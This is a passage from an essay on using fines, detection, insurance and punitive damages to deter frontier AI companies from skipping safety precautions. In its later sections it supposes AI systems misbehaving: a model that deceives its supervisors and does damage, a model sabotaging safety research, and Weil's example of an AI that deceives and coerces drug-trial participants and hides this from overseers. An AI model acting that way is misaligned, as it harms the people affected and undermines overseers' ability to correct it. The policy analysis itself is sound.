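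To study severity, researchers look for people who face different sentences for the same crime. In Florida, penalties become much harsher on an offender's eighteenth birthday. *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (Lee and McCrary, 2009) found that the odds of offending dropped by only about 2 percent at that age. Other studies found larger effects. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third conviction could bring a sentence of 25 years to life. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007) estimated that this reduced felony arrests among people with two strikes by 17 to 20 percent. In 2006 Italy released thousands of prisoners early, but those who reoffended would have to serve the rest of their original sentences. *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, 2009) found that each additional month left on a former prisoner's sentence reduced reoffending by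 about 1.3 percent.

So severity matters somewhat, at least when offenders know exactly what they face, as the Italian prisoners did. The studies of policing also measure more than the effect of likelier punishment, because a guard outside a building makes it harder to steal a car there, whether or not the thief would later be punished.

The gap between the deterrent effects of certainty and severity is probably smaller for companies. Many street offenders are young men acting on impulse, who may give little thought to the later years of a prison sentence, the punishment in these studies. A company can pay lawyers to read the statute, and losing $2 billion is twice as bad for it as losing $1 billion. It should therefore behave more like the risk-neutral offender in the theory, although its managers can ignore small probabilities as easily as anyone else.

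There is less evidence on companies, but it suggests that visible enforcement strongly improves compliance. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) found that one additional fine against an American pulp or paper mill reduced violations at mills across the state by about two thirds in the following year. Most of the improvement came from mills that had not been fined, which had apparently learned that the regulator was serious. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) studied press releases that the US workplace safety agency issued about companies it had penalized. It found that a single press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 additional inspections would have.

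Neither study separates the size of a fine from the probability of paying it, but both suggest that companies revise their estimate of that probability when they see the regulator act. If regulators imposed ruinous fines only once in a generation, companies would have very little to learn from. This is a particular problem for frontier AI, where regulators have hardly any record of enforcement and every company has to guess how likely a fine is.

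### What changes for a large company and a catastrophe

The argument for maximum fines hardly matters after a $10 trillion catastrophe, because the invented company should pay the full $500 billion anyway, and nobody could seriously call that disproportionate to the harm. But the state can't raise the fine any further to make up for catching fewer offenders, so every cut in the probability of liability reduces deterrence.

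Spending more on investigation after the catastrophe doesn't add much deterrence either. The catastrophe has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, so raising the chance of catching the company afterward by one percentage point adds $5 million to its expected sanction. If inspectors instead look for the skipped precaution before any catastrophe, and the fine for skipping it is $20 billion, each additional percentage point adds $200 million, forty times as much.

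A regulator that fines the omission can trade off the size of the fine against the chance of discovery. It could deter the company with a fine of just over $4 billion and a 50 percent chance of discovery, or with a fine of $500 billion and a chance of just over 0.4 percent.

Two of the usual objections to the second policy are weaker here. Risk aversion matters less because most shareholders own small pieces of many companies and would not be ruined by losing one. The company's executives are more exposed, since their careers and much of their wealth depend on it. Unequal wealth matters less because there are only a handful of companies, so a regulator can decide separately how closely to inspect each one. It would matter again if the same inspectors also had to cover hundreds of small developers.

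Hiding violations is a much bigger problem. With a $500 billion fine, reducing the chance of discovery by a tenth of a percentage point would save the company $500 million in expected fines. It could do this without destroying evidence, by not running safety tests whose results might incriminate it. Everyone, including the company, would then know less about the model.

Courts would probably hesitate too. A judge who orders a company to pay everything it has, for an omission that has not yet hurt anyone, also punishes its employees, its customers and the pension funds that own its shares. The constitutional objection is also strongest here, because the fine would be fifty times the expected harm. And if a late safety report carried the same $500 billion fine, a company that had missed the deadline would face no further penalty for skipping the precaution as well.

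Catching offenders less often would save the state some inspectors' salaries. Suppose a 50 percent chance of discovery costs $200 million a year more than a 0.4 percent chance, and the company decides once a year whether to take a precaution. If concealment or a reluctant judge weakens the threat and the company skips the precaution, society's expected loss is $8 billion. A ruinous fine with rare detection is then the better policy only if the chance of that failure is below 2.5 percent.

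## Comparing the fine with what a frontier AI company can pay

The $500 billion that the invented company can pay is only a round number, and real frontier AI companies differ a lot in what they could pay. None of them could pay for an AI disaster that does $10 trillion of harm, but at least some could pay for one that does $1 billion. For harms in between, whether a company could pay depends on the company and on the probability of liability.

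### What the companies have

In early December 2026, OpenAI was still trying to close a funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and expected to burn $45 billion of cash that year (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). Its shares don't trade publicly, so it doesn't have to publish its accounts. It also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

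Anthropic, which makes Claude, raised more than $100 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November. Before the sale it had $131 billion in cash, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It owes lenders $6.2 billion, according to *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (Associated Press, 2026). It reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (ABC News, 2026) attributes $94 billion of that to an accounting adjustment, so the operating loss is a better guide to what the company could pay.

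Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta, which owns Facebook, can pay for AI out of their advertising profits. Alphabet's market value first passed $4 trillion in January 2026. At the end of June, the company was one of only two American companies outside banking with more cash than Anthropic, according to Williams's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). The figures for Alphabet's latest quarter come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Meta was worth slightly more than $1.5 trillion in November, judging by a comparison in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Its other figures come from its 2025 results.

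| | Market value | Cash and short-term investments | Debt | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | Not published | Not published | $35 billion (forecast for 2026) | Loss of $13.5 billion (third quarter of 2026) |
| Anthropic | $1.4 trillion | About $230 billion | $6.2 billion | $33.2 billion (first nine months of 2026) | Loss of $0.6 billion (third quarter of 2026) |
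| Alphabet | About $4 trillion (January 2026) | More than $131 billion (June 2026) | $46.5 billion (end of 2025) | $127.6 billion (third quarter of 2026) | Profit of $40.6 billion (third quarter of 2026) |
| Meta | Over $1.5 trillion | $82 billion (end of 2025) | $59 billion (end of 2025) | $201 billion (2025) | Profit of $83 billion (2025) |

### Why a court could not collect the market value

A company's market value is its share price times its number of shares, and the share price depends on the profits investors expect. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year, and its market value is roughly 20 times that annual figure. Since it made an operating loss that quarter, nearly all of its market value comes from profits it has not yet earned.

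A court can't seize those profits. It can take cash, buildings and computer chips, but not the researchers, who are free to work somewhere else. It could seize the models, but a government probably wouldn't want to sell a model that had just caused a catastrophe.

The company could also pay in its own shares. In 2020, the California utility PG&E paid about half of a $13.5 billion settlement with wildfire victims in stock. But the value of the shares would depend on how investors saw the company after the disaster. By then its customers may have left, and regulators may have taken its main product off the market. Losing their AI business would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than Alphabet, which would still have its search business.

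Creditors take some of the money too. A company's market value is what is left for shareholders after its debts, and a disaster reduces the value of the business but not its debts. If a company has $1 trillion of assets and owes $200 billion, its shareholders own $800 billion. If the assets lose half their value, the shareholders' part falls to $300 billion.

AI companies have also promised to buy computing power. Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion, including $70 billion within a year, ABC News reports. Alphabet's commitments total $1.08 trillion (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). These are mostly payments for things the companies have not yet received, so they are not debts in the usual sense, but if a company broke the contracts, its suppliers could claim for their losses. Those losses would probably be less than the full price, because the suppliers could rent the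 computers to someone else.

When an American company can't pay everyone, a bankruptcy court ranks the claims. Lenders with collateral come first and can take it. The costs of the bankruptcy follow, along with some wages and taxes. Ordinary creditors, who include bondholders, suppliers and people the company has injured, then share what remains in proportion to their claims. If the court liquidates the company, a fine that doesn't compensate anyone for a financial loss comes after all of these. In the invented catastrophe, the victims' $10 trillion of claims would use up the $500 billion before the treasury received any of the fine.

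Lenders would be paid before a punitive fine, which gives them less reason to ask whether the company is behaving safely. This ranking does not weaken deterrence for shareholders, because they lose everything whoever gets the money.

Shareholders have *limited liability*, which means they can lose what they paid for their shares but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. An investor with $1 billion in the company and $50 billion elsewhere keeps the $50 billion, however much harm the company does.

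### What BP paid for Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, an explosion wrecked the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for the oil company BP. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. In January 2018 BP estimated its total cost at about $65 billion before tax. That total included $4 billion to settle criminal charges and $20.8 billion to settle with the federal government and five states. Much of the rest went to the cleanup and to compensation for local businesses.

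BP's market value just before the explosion was roughly $190 billion, and its profit in 2009 was about $17 billion. The bill came to a third of that value, or nearly four years of profit at the 2009 level. BP's share price fell by more than half within ten weeks, but the company survived. It raised money by selling oil fields and other assets, and it had more than 15 years to pay the largest settlement.

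Tax relief reduced the burden of BP's $65 billion bill. In 2016, when the total stood at $61.6 billion, BP reported that the cost after tax relief was $44 billion. BP might have paid much less if it had relied on a federal cap, which it agreed not to do. The cap limited its liability for economic losses to $75 million unless it had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. A legal cap can therefore keep a payment far below what a company could afford.

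BP's case shows that a large, profitable company can pay a third of its value and stay in business. A court might have been able to collect more, since nobody tried to take everything BP owned. An AI company might find it harder to survive paying the same share. BP's other oil fields were worth about as much after the spill as before it, but an AI company's customers might stop trusting all its models at once.

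### Which fines the companies could pay

BP's experience suggests a rough rule that a court could collect half of a company's pre-disaster market value. Under this rule, the most a court could collect is about $625 billion from OpenAI, $700 billion from Anthropic, $750 billion from Meta and $2 trillion from Alphabet. The rule probably overestimates what OpenAI and Anthropic could pay, since they have no other large business to fall back on.

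The table compares these limits with the fine that the formula requires, which is the harm divided by the probability of liability.

| Harm | Fine if the probability is 0.5 | Companies that can't pay | Fine if the probability is 0.1 | Companies that can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2 billion | None | $10 billion | None |
| $100 billion | $200 billion | None | $1 trillion | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta |
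| $1 trillion | $2 trillion | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta (Alphabet is at its limit) | $10 trillion | All four |
| $10 trillion | $20 trillion | All four | $100 trillion | All four |

The cleanup after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant cost about $1 billion. All four companies could pay the fine for a disaster of that size, even if a multiplier of ten raised it to about $10 billion, which OpenAI spends in less than three months.

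The US National Hurricane Center estimates that Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005. A $200 billion fine for a disaster on roughly that scale would strain every company in the table. Alphabet could cover it with about 15 months of operating profit. Anthropic has enough cash to pay it, but would then struggle to pay its suppliers. OpenAI would probably have to hand over shares, because it loses money and can't borrow cheaply.

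Harms of $1 trillion or more have fewer precedents. In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated that a hypothetical cyberattack on a major payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years.

In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund projected that COVID-19 would cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (Cutler and Summers, 2020) estimated a cost of $16 trillion for the United States alone. Less than half of that was lost output, and the rest was the value placed on deaths and poor health. If an AI model helped someone start a pandemic as bad as COVID-19, no frontier AI company could pay a fine equal to either estimate.

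All four companies could therefore pay the formula's fine for a $1 billion disaster, and probably for a $100 billion one if they had an even chance of being held liable. None could come close to paying it for a $10 trillion disaster. Even together they could not pay it, because their combined worth is about $8 trillion, less than the harm itself.

The formula works only for harms up to py, where y is the most a company can pay and p is the probability of liability. For Anthropic this limit is $350 billion if p is 0.5, but only $70 billion if p is 0.1. For Alphabet the limits are $1 trillion and $200 billion. Better investigation can raise p, which makes the formula work for larger harms even if the company gets no richer.

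### Why care stops rising with the danger

Shavell explains that a party whose assets don't cover the harm it causes may take part in harmful activities too much, a problem he analyzed earlier in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Once the fine equals everything the company has, further harm can't increase what it pays, so it has no reason to spend more on preventing that harm.

If q is the chance of a catastrophe and h is the harm, the company's expected payment is

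q × p × (the smaller of h/p and y), or q × (the smaller of h and py).

If p is 0.5 and y is $500 billion, py is $250 billion. The next table applies this figure to a precaution that removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe.

| Harm from the catastrophe | Fine under the formula | Fine the company can pay | Value of the precaution to society | Most the company would spend on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
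| $100 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $250 billion | $500 billion | $500 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion |
| $1 trillion | $2 trillion | $500 billion | $1 billion | $0.25 billion |
| $10 trillion | $20 trillion | $500 billion | $10 billion | $0.25 billion |

The last row shows the invented company's situation. Its largest expected payment is 0.0005 × $500 billion, or $0.25 billion, so it will skip the $2 billion precaution. Alphabet would do the same in its place, because with a limit of $2 trillion, its largest expected payment would be $1 billion, only half the $2 billion it would save. If a small developer with $10 billion could build an equally dangerous model, the threat of a fine would be weaker still, because its largest expected payment would be $5 million.

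The company would also lose customers after a catastrophe, whether or not a court held it liable. Suppose the invented company is worth $1 trillion before the catastrophe and $500 billion afterward. It would lose that $500 billion in every catastrophe, so the expected loss is $0.5 billion. The expected fine adds $0.25 billion, which brings the total to $0.75 billion, still well short of the $2 billion saving. Even if every catastrophe destroyed the whole company, its shareholders' expected loss would be only $1 billion.

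The problem is worst for precautions that limit the damage without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the company could spend $100 million on an emergency shutdown system that would limit the harm to $1 trillion instead of $10 trillion. The system would prevent $9 billion of expected harm. But a catastrophe would cost the company $500 billion either way, so a fine gives it no reason to buy the system.

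Fault-based liability works a little better than strict liability here, as Shavell showed in 1986. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $200 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, the company wouldn't take it, because it would reduce the company's expected payment by only $125 million, from $250 million to $125 million. If the law requires the precaution and a company that complies pays nothing, complying saves the full $250 million, so the company takes the precaution. But fault-based liability can't make the $2 billion precaution worthwhile, because the company can never save more than its expected payment.

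The prospect of bankruptcy can also lead a firm to take more care, sometimes too much. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) pointed out that such a firm gets a discount on precautions, because the money it spends on them would otherwise go to its creditors if an accident happened. For the invented company, the discount is tiny. Spending $2 billion on safety would leave it with $2 billion less to lose in an accident, which is worth $1 million at an accident probability of 0.0005.

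A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause also has little reason to insure against the part it would never have to pay, which is one argument for compulsory insurance.

### When nobody is left to collect

No court would survive a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the probability of liability would be zero. The formula divides the harm by that probability, so the fine would be undefined. Greater wealth would not help, because no court would be left to fine even a company that could pay $20 trillion.

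Catastrophes other than human extinction could also have this problem. Some people might survive, but without working courts. Or a company that controlled a very powerful model might become too strong for any government to make it pay. The fine would give the company no reason to prevent these outcomes, which are the ones that most need preventing. If no one could collect the fine after one in ten of the invented company's possible catastrophes, its expected payment would fall from $250 million to $225 million.

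The company's managers would also die in an extinction, so they have a reason to be careful even without a law, but it may not be strong enough. An executive who owns 1 percent of the company gains $20 million if it saves $2 billion by skipping the precaution. That is worthwhile for any executive who would accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death for that much money. Some people would refuse, but others take larger risks for less, and this calculation leaves out the other eight billion people who would die.

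A fine can help prevent extinction only if the state can impose it beforehand, for example when inspectors discover that a company has skipped a precaution. As Shavell notes, a company also needs far less wealth for such an act-based sanction to work. The $20 billion act-based fine for the invented company's omission is within the estimated limits of all four real companies.

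## Making money penalties go further before turning to prison

The invented company can't pay the $20 trillion that the formula requires after a catastrophe, but a legislature can still fine it for skipping the precaution, detect skipped precautions more often, or collect more from the companies it catches.

### Fining the omission

An act-based fine is affordable because it covers only the expected harm, which is a thousandth of the full harm when the odds of a catastrophe are 1 in 1,000. If inspectors discover half of all skipped precautions, the fine is

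$10 billion / 0.5 = $20 billion.

The company could pay this 25 times over. Its expected fine is $10 billion, five times what it saves by skipping the precaution.

Shavell notes that safety and environmental rules typically punish dangerous acts whether or not the acts cause harm. For example, an aviation regulator can fine an airline for skipping an engine inspection even if the plane lands safely.

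The drawback, as with any charge set in advance, is that officials have to estimate the harm and its probability. If they mistakenly put the chance of the hypothetical catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, they will set the fine at $2 billion. The company will then expect to pay $1 billion, so it will skip the precaution. Officials who are confident that the precaution is worthwhile can guard against this mistake by also checking that the fine is well above $4 billion, the amount that would just outweigh the saving.

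The law might also require the wrong precautions, which is harder to guard against. Suppose it requires companies to protect their models from theft and to test whether the models can help someone make a biological weapon. If the main danger is instead that a model will sabotage the company's safety research, a company can obey both rules, pay no fine and have no reason to look for the problem. A harm-based fine applies whatever the cause of the harm, which is another reason to keep one as well. Officials could also fine companies for failing to investigate risks or for hiding what they find.

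### Discovering more omissions

Doubling the probability of discovery halves the fine that the state needs.

| Chance of discovering the omission | Fine based on expected harm | Fine that just outweighs the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 billion | $40 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| 25% | $40 billion | $8 billion |
| 50% | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| 100% | $10 billion | $2 billion |

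The invented company could pay any of these fines, but a developer with only $10 billion could not. A fine would deter that developer from saving $2 billion only if the chance of discovery were above 20 percent.

Without special effort, the chance may be much lower than that. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee 1981) argued that most corporate crimes are easy to conceal. Price-fixing is an exception because it often involves dozens of companies, any of which might give the others away. A safety violation can stay inside one company, and the people it endangers may never know. It also tends to involve questions of judgment, so employees can talk themselves into it without feeling that they are breaking the law, and then they don't expect to be caught.

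Several imperfect checks can be effective together. If an audit has a 30 percent chance of finding an omission and an employee independently has a 30 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 percent. The combined chance is lower if the checks share a weakness, such as relying on the same incomplete records.

### Inspectors inside the companies

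In October 2026, Anthropic started giving six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

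OpenAI's arrangements, announced in November, are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organizations, including METR. Another of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models try to undermine OpenAI's methods for controlling them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the program looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but praised the choice of evaluators and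 pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to let them in.

The public still sees only part of what the evaluators see. Anthropic does not publish information about computing power and training that it considers commercially sensitive, though a regulator might need that information to tell whether the company had skipped a precaution. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to describe what the report left out.

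Secrecy of this kind would weaken a fine. Suppose evaluators notice 60 percent of omissions, but redactions hide half of those from the regulator. The probability of discovery is then 30 percent, so the fine has to rise from about $17 billion to $33 billion. A legislature could avoid this by letting evaluators show the regulator their full findings in confidence, while still keeping trade secrets from competitors.

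Access for evaluators would probably also have to be compulsory. Under a $20 billion fine, letting in evaluators who raise the chance of discovery from 10 to 50 percent adds $8 billion to the expected fine for skipping a precaution. That gives any company that might skip one a good reason to keep evaluators out, though it matters little to a company that never would.

Nobody yet knows how often evaluators would notice a skipped precaution. A regulator could find out by arranging for a company to skip a few precautions that are safe to omit and counting how many of these omissions the evaluators report.

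### Rewards and confessions

Employees may know about an omission long before any inspector does. Under US securities law, informants receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. Even 1 percent of a $20 billion fine would be $200 million. The same fine would reduce the value of a $1 trillion company by 2 percent, so an employee with $10 million of its shares would lose only $200,000.

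A reward is a transfer, like a fine, so society loses little by paying it. But investigators have to check the false or exaggerated reports that large rewards attract, and an informant paid a share of the fine might wait to report a small violation until it became a big one. Companies may also respond by telling fewer employees about safety decisions, which could make those decisions worse.

The state can also offer a smaller penalty to companies that report themselves. With a $20 billion fine and a 50 percent chance of discovery, a company that skips a precaution and stays silent expects to pay $10 billion. If the penalty for confessing is $9 billion, it does better to confess. The offer barely weakens deterrence, since $9 billion is still far more than the $2 billion the company saves by skipping the precaution, and the regulator learns of the danger while there may be time to remove it.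 But if the penalty for confessing were only $1 billion, the company could skip the precaution, profit from the model, then confess and come out $1 billion ahead.

Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, reports that companies rarely confess despite legal incentives to do so. One reason may be that they don't expect to be caught. If the chance of discovery is only 5 percent, staying silent about an omission that carries a $20 billion fine has an expected cost of $1 billion, while confessing in exchange for half the fine costs $10 billion. Leniency works only if companies already think discovery is fairly likely, so audits and inspectors have to come first.

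Coffee also criticizes courts for giving generous discounts to companies whose compliance programs failed. He would reserve leniency for conduct that helps deter crime, such as turning in the people responsible. Some economists he discusses worry that harsh penalties lead companies to monitor staff less, because finding and reporting a crime becomes more expensive. A discount for companies that find and report their own violations would reduce this problem.

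### Installments and shares

If the fine is still more than the company can readily pay, the state can try to collect more by taking installments from future profits. Becker called for flexible installments so that more offenders could pay their fines and avoid other punishments. If the invented company paid $20 billion a year for 20 years, the total would be $400 billion, worth about $250 billion today at 5 percent interest.

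But those future profits are already part of the company's market value, so installments mainly help the state collect that value without breaking up the business. They can't make the company pay more than it will ever earn. Coffee doubted that installments would help much, since a court would have to charge very high interest. He also thought banks would be reluctant to lend a convicted company the money for its fine, particularly if victims were about to sue. An AI company's researchers could also leave for a rival that doesn't owe 20 years of fines.

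Coffee himself proposes an *equity fine*, which a company pays in new shares. Oxford Law Blogs (2021) gives the example of a $50 billion company that must give a victims' fund stock worth 15 percent of its market value. Suppose the company has one billion shares worth $50 each. It issues about 176 million more to the fund, which then owns 15 percent of the company. The company is still worth $50 billion, but each share is now worth $42.50. The old shareholders have lost $7.5 billion to the fund, while the company has as much cash as before to pay its staff and lenders. Columbia Law School's *Suits in Cuffs* describes a version with fines of up to 20 percent of the company's stock.

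A fine paid in shares suits an AI company that is worth a lot but loses money. OpenAI would find it hard to pay a $20 billion fine in cash, but the same fine in shares would be only 1.6 percent of its valuation. A court would have to value the shares, though, because they don't trade publicly.

An equity fine is much less useful after a catastrophe, because the catastrophe also lowers the value of the shares. Keeping the shares could also corrupt the government, which would profit from the company's success and might hesitate to impose expensive safety rules. The government should therefore sell them.

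Shareholders may not be the right people to punish. Coffee reports that institutions such as mutual funds and pension funds hold over 70 percent of the stock in large American companies. They own shares in so many companies that a fine on one hardly affects them, and they gain little by watching any of them closely. He suggests that much larger penalties might change this. He also argues that senior managers are the hardest group to deter and the best placed to prevent violations. He proposes cutting the incentive pay of the whole senior team when a company is convicted.

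Suppose an executive who owns no shares will receive a $50 million bonus if the model comes out on time, and meeting the deadline requires skipping the precaution. A fine on the company might not cost this executive anything. If the chance of discovery were 50 percent, a personal fine of more than $100 million would work, provided the executive had that much.

### Minimum capital and insurance

A company can also make itself harder to fine by borrowing heavily and paying the money out to its shareholders, or by putting the dangerous work in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. Atkinson (2024) cites a study by Che and Spier of companies that arrange their finances to escape liability. Remedies in the literature include making lenders liable and making shareholders pay from their own assets.

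A minimum capital rule is a simpler remedy. It would require every frontier developer to keep a set amount of money out of reach of its other creditors. If the chance of discovery is 50 percent, $20 billion is enough to pay the fine for skipping the precaution. If investors want a 10 percent return and the money is held in safe assets that earn 5 percent, holding that much costs the company $1 billion a year. The rule would also shut out small developers, including careful ones, and protect the largest companies from competition.

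Compulsory insurance makes another company's money available to victims. It can also encourage care, since an insurer may inspect its customers and charge the careless ones more. This works well for cars because an insurer with 10,000 drivers knows roughly how often they crash, and they are unlikely to all crash at once. But there are only a few frontier AI companies, and no records of catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

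The amounts insured are also too small. If the invented company had to buy $10 billion of cover, the precaution would reduce the insurer's expected payments by 0.0005 × $10 billion, or $5 million, so the insurer would offer a discount of about that much. The precaution costs $2 billion, and a discount that large would require $4 trillion of cover. The broker Aon estimates that reinsurers, which insure other insurers against very large losses, had only about $700 billion of capital worldwide in 2024.

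Insurance can still pay the victims of smaller AI accidents. But it should not cover act-based fines unless the insurer can tell whether a company took its precautions. Otherwise, the coverage would remove the company's reason to take them.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when companies wanted to build nuclear power plants but could not have paid for a severe accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which combines insurance with a limit on liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the insurance and liability amounts.

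| Source of compensation | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million per site | The insurers of the plant that had the accident |
| Shared pool | About $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion | The owners of all the reactors |
| Surcharge on the pool | 5 percent, or about $0.75 billion | The owners of all the reactors |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | No fixed amount | Congress decides |

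Owners pay into the pool only after an accident whose damages exceed the private insurance, and they pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the $15 billion could take more than six years. In return for the limit on their liability, owners give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation, which makes it easier for victims to win.

The private insurance is cheap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million, or roughly 0.2 percent of the cover. No accident has required money from the shared pool. The largest total payment, about $71 million, followed the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

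A worse accident could exceed the limit. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the scheme a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. Supporters reply that it gives victims a reliable source of compensation, which ordinary lawsuits might provide more slowly or not at all.

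The scheme is better at compensating victims than at deterring accidents. After a severe accident, the owner of the failed reactor pays the same $158 million into the pool as the owner of any other reactor. This gives owners some reason to care about safety at other plants, but a careless owner bears only about 1 percent of the pool's cost. Losing the reactor is probably a stronger deterrent.

A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members. Half the combined market value of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet is about $4 trillion, and a catastrophe might reduce the value of all four at once, just when victims needed the money.

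The nuclear law also shows how act-based penalties can make up for weak liability. The government covers the entire liability of the contractors that run the Energy Department's nuclear sites, so accident claims alone give them little reason to be careful. But the department can fine contractors for breaking safety rules, and employees and directors who break them knowingly and willfully can face criminal penalties.

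### When money penalties are spent

Money penalties are spent when no act-based fine that the offender can afford, at any achievable probability of discovery, outweighs the gain. If p is the highest achievable probability, y is the most that the state can collect and g is the gain, this happens when

py < g.

Coffee called this problem the "deterrence trap" and illustrated it with a company that has $10 million and could gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of catching the company is 8 percent, the fine has to be $12.5 million to deter the crime, which is more than the company can pay. The table compares his example with some AI developers.

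| Offender | Gain | Most it can pay | Highest achievable chance of discovery | Highest expected fine | Are money penalties spent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee's company | $1 million | $10 million | 8% | $0.8 million | Yes |
| The invented AI company | $2 billion | $500 billion | 50% | $250 billion | No |
| A small developer that is hard to inspect | $2 billion | $10 billion | 10% | $1 billion | Yes |
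| The same developer with evaluators inside | $2 billion | $10 billion | 50% | $5 billion | No |
| The invented company in a race with rivals | $300 billion | $500 billion | 50% | $250 billion | Yes |

In the last row, the company believes that skipping the precaution would let it release its model before its rivals, and that being first is worth $300 billion. This may be the most realistic case in which a fine fails to deter a rich company. A regulator that counts only the cost of the precaution would badly underestimate what the company gains by skipping it.

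What counts as "achievable" depends partly on cost. The proof that fines should come before prison holds the probability of discovery fixed, so it doesn't show that the state must hire every possible inspector before threatening anyone with prison. If raising that probability by a few percentage points would cost $1 billion a year, a prison term that deters equally well might be cheaper.

The regulator also has to apply the test separately to the people who make the decision. The executive with the $50 million bonus might own only $60 million. With a 50 percent chance of discovery, the highest expected fine is then $30 million, which is less than the bonus, even though the company could still pay more. If the board can't or won't remove the bonus, fining the company may not be enough.

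The test assumes that officials can identify the omission in advance. If nobody knew a precaution was necessary, there is no omission to fine, and prison would be hard to justify too. Sometimes a smaller accident reveals the missing precaution first, and a court could then award punitive damages that reflect the risk of a larger one.

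## Charging for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident happens

A *near miss* is an accident that is small enough for the company to pay for and shares causes with a possible catastrophe. Suppose the invented company's model deceives the people supervising it and does $100 million of damage before they shut it down. The company can easily pay for that. But the deception may show that the same model could have done $10 trillion of damage, an amount no court could collect.

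The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposed that an AI developer compensate the victims of a small accident and also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. The developer would owe the punitive damages even if it had been neither malicious nor reckless.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation plus an equal share of the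 $2 billion, or $20 million, in punitive damages.

Unlike an act-based fine, this charge doesn't require officials to know which precaution was missing. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Weil said that a developer unsure of its model might wait six months for better tools to examine it, a choice that no regulator would have known to require.

### Weil's formula

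Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives this formula for the punitive damages S that one plaintiff receives:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. CP is the harm to this plaintiff, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer could expect to cause. The first fraction therefore gives each plaintiff a share of N proportional to their injury.

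The second fraction adjusts that share according to how closely the injury is connected to the catastrophe. EP is an elasticity that equals 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 percent. EA is the average elasticity for all compensable harms.

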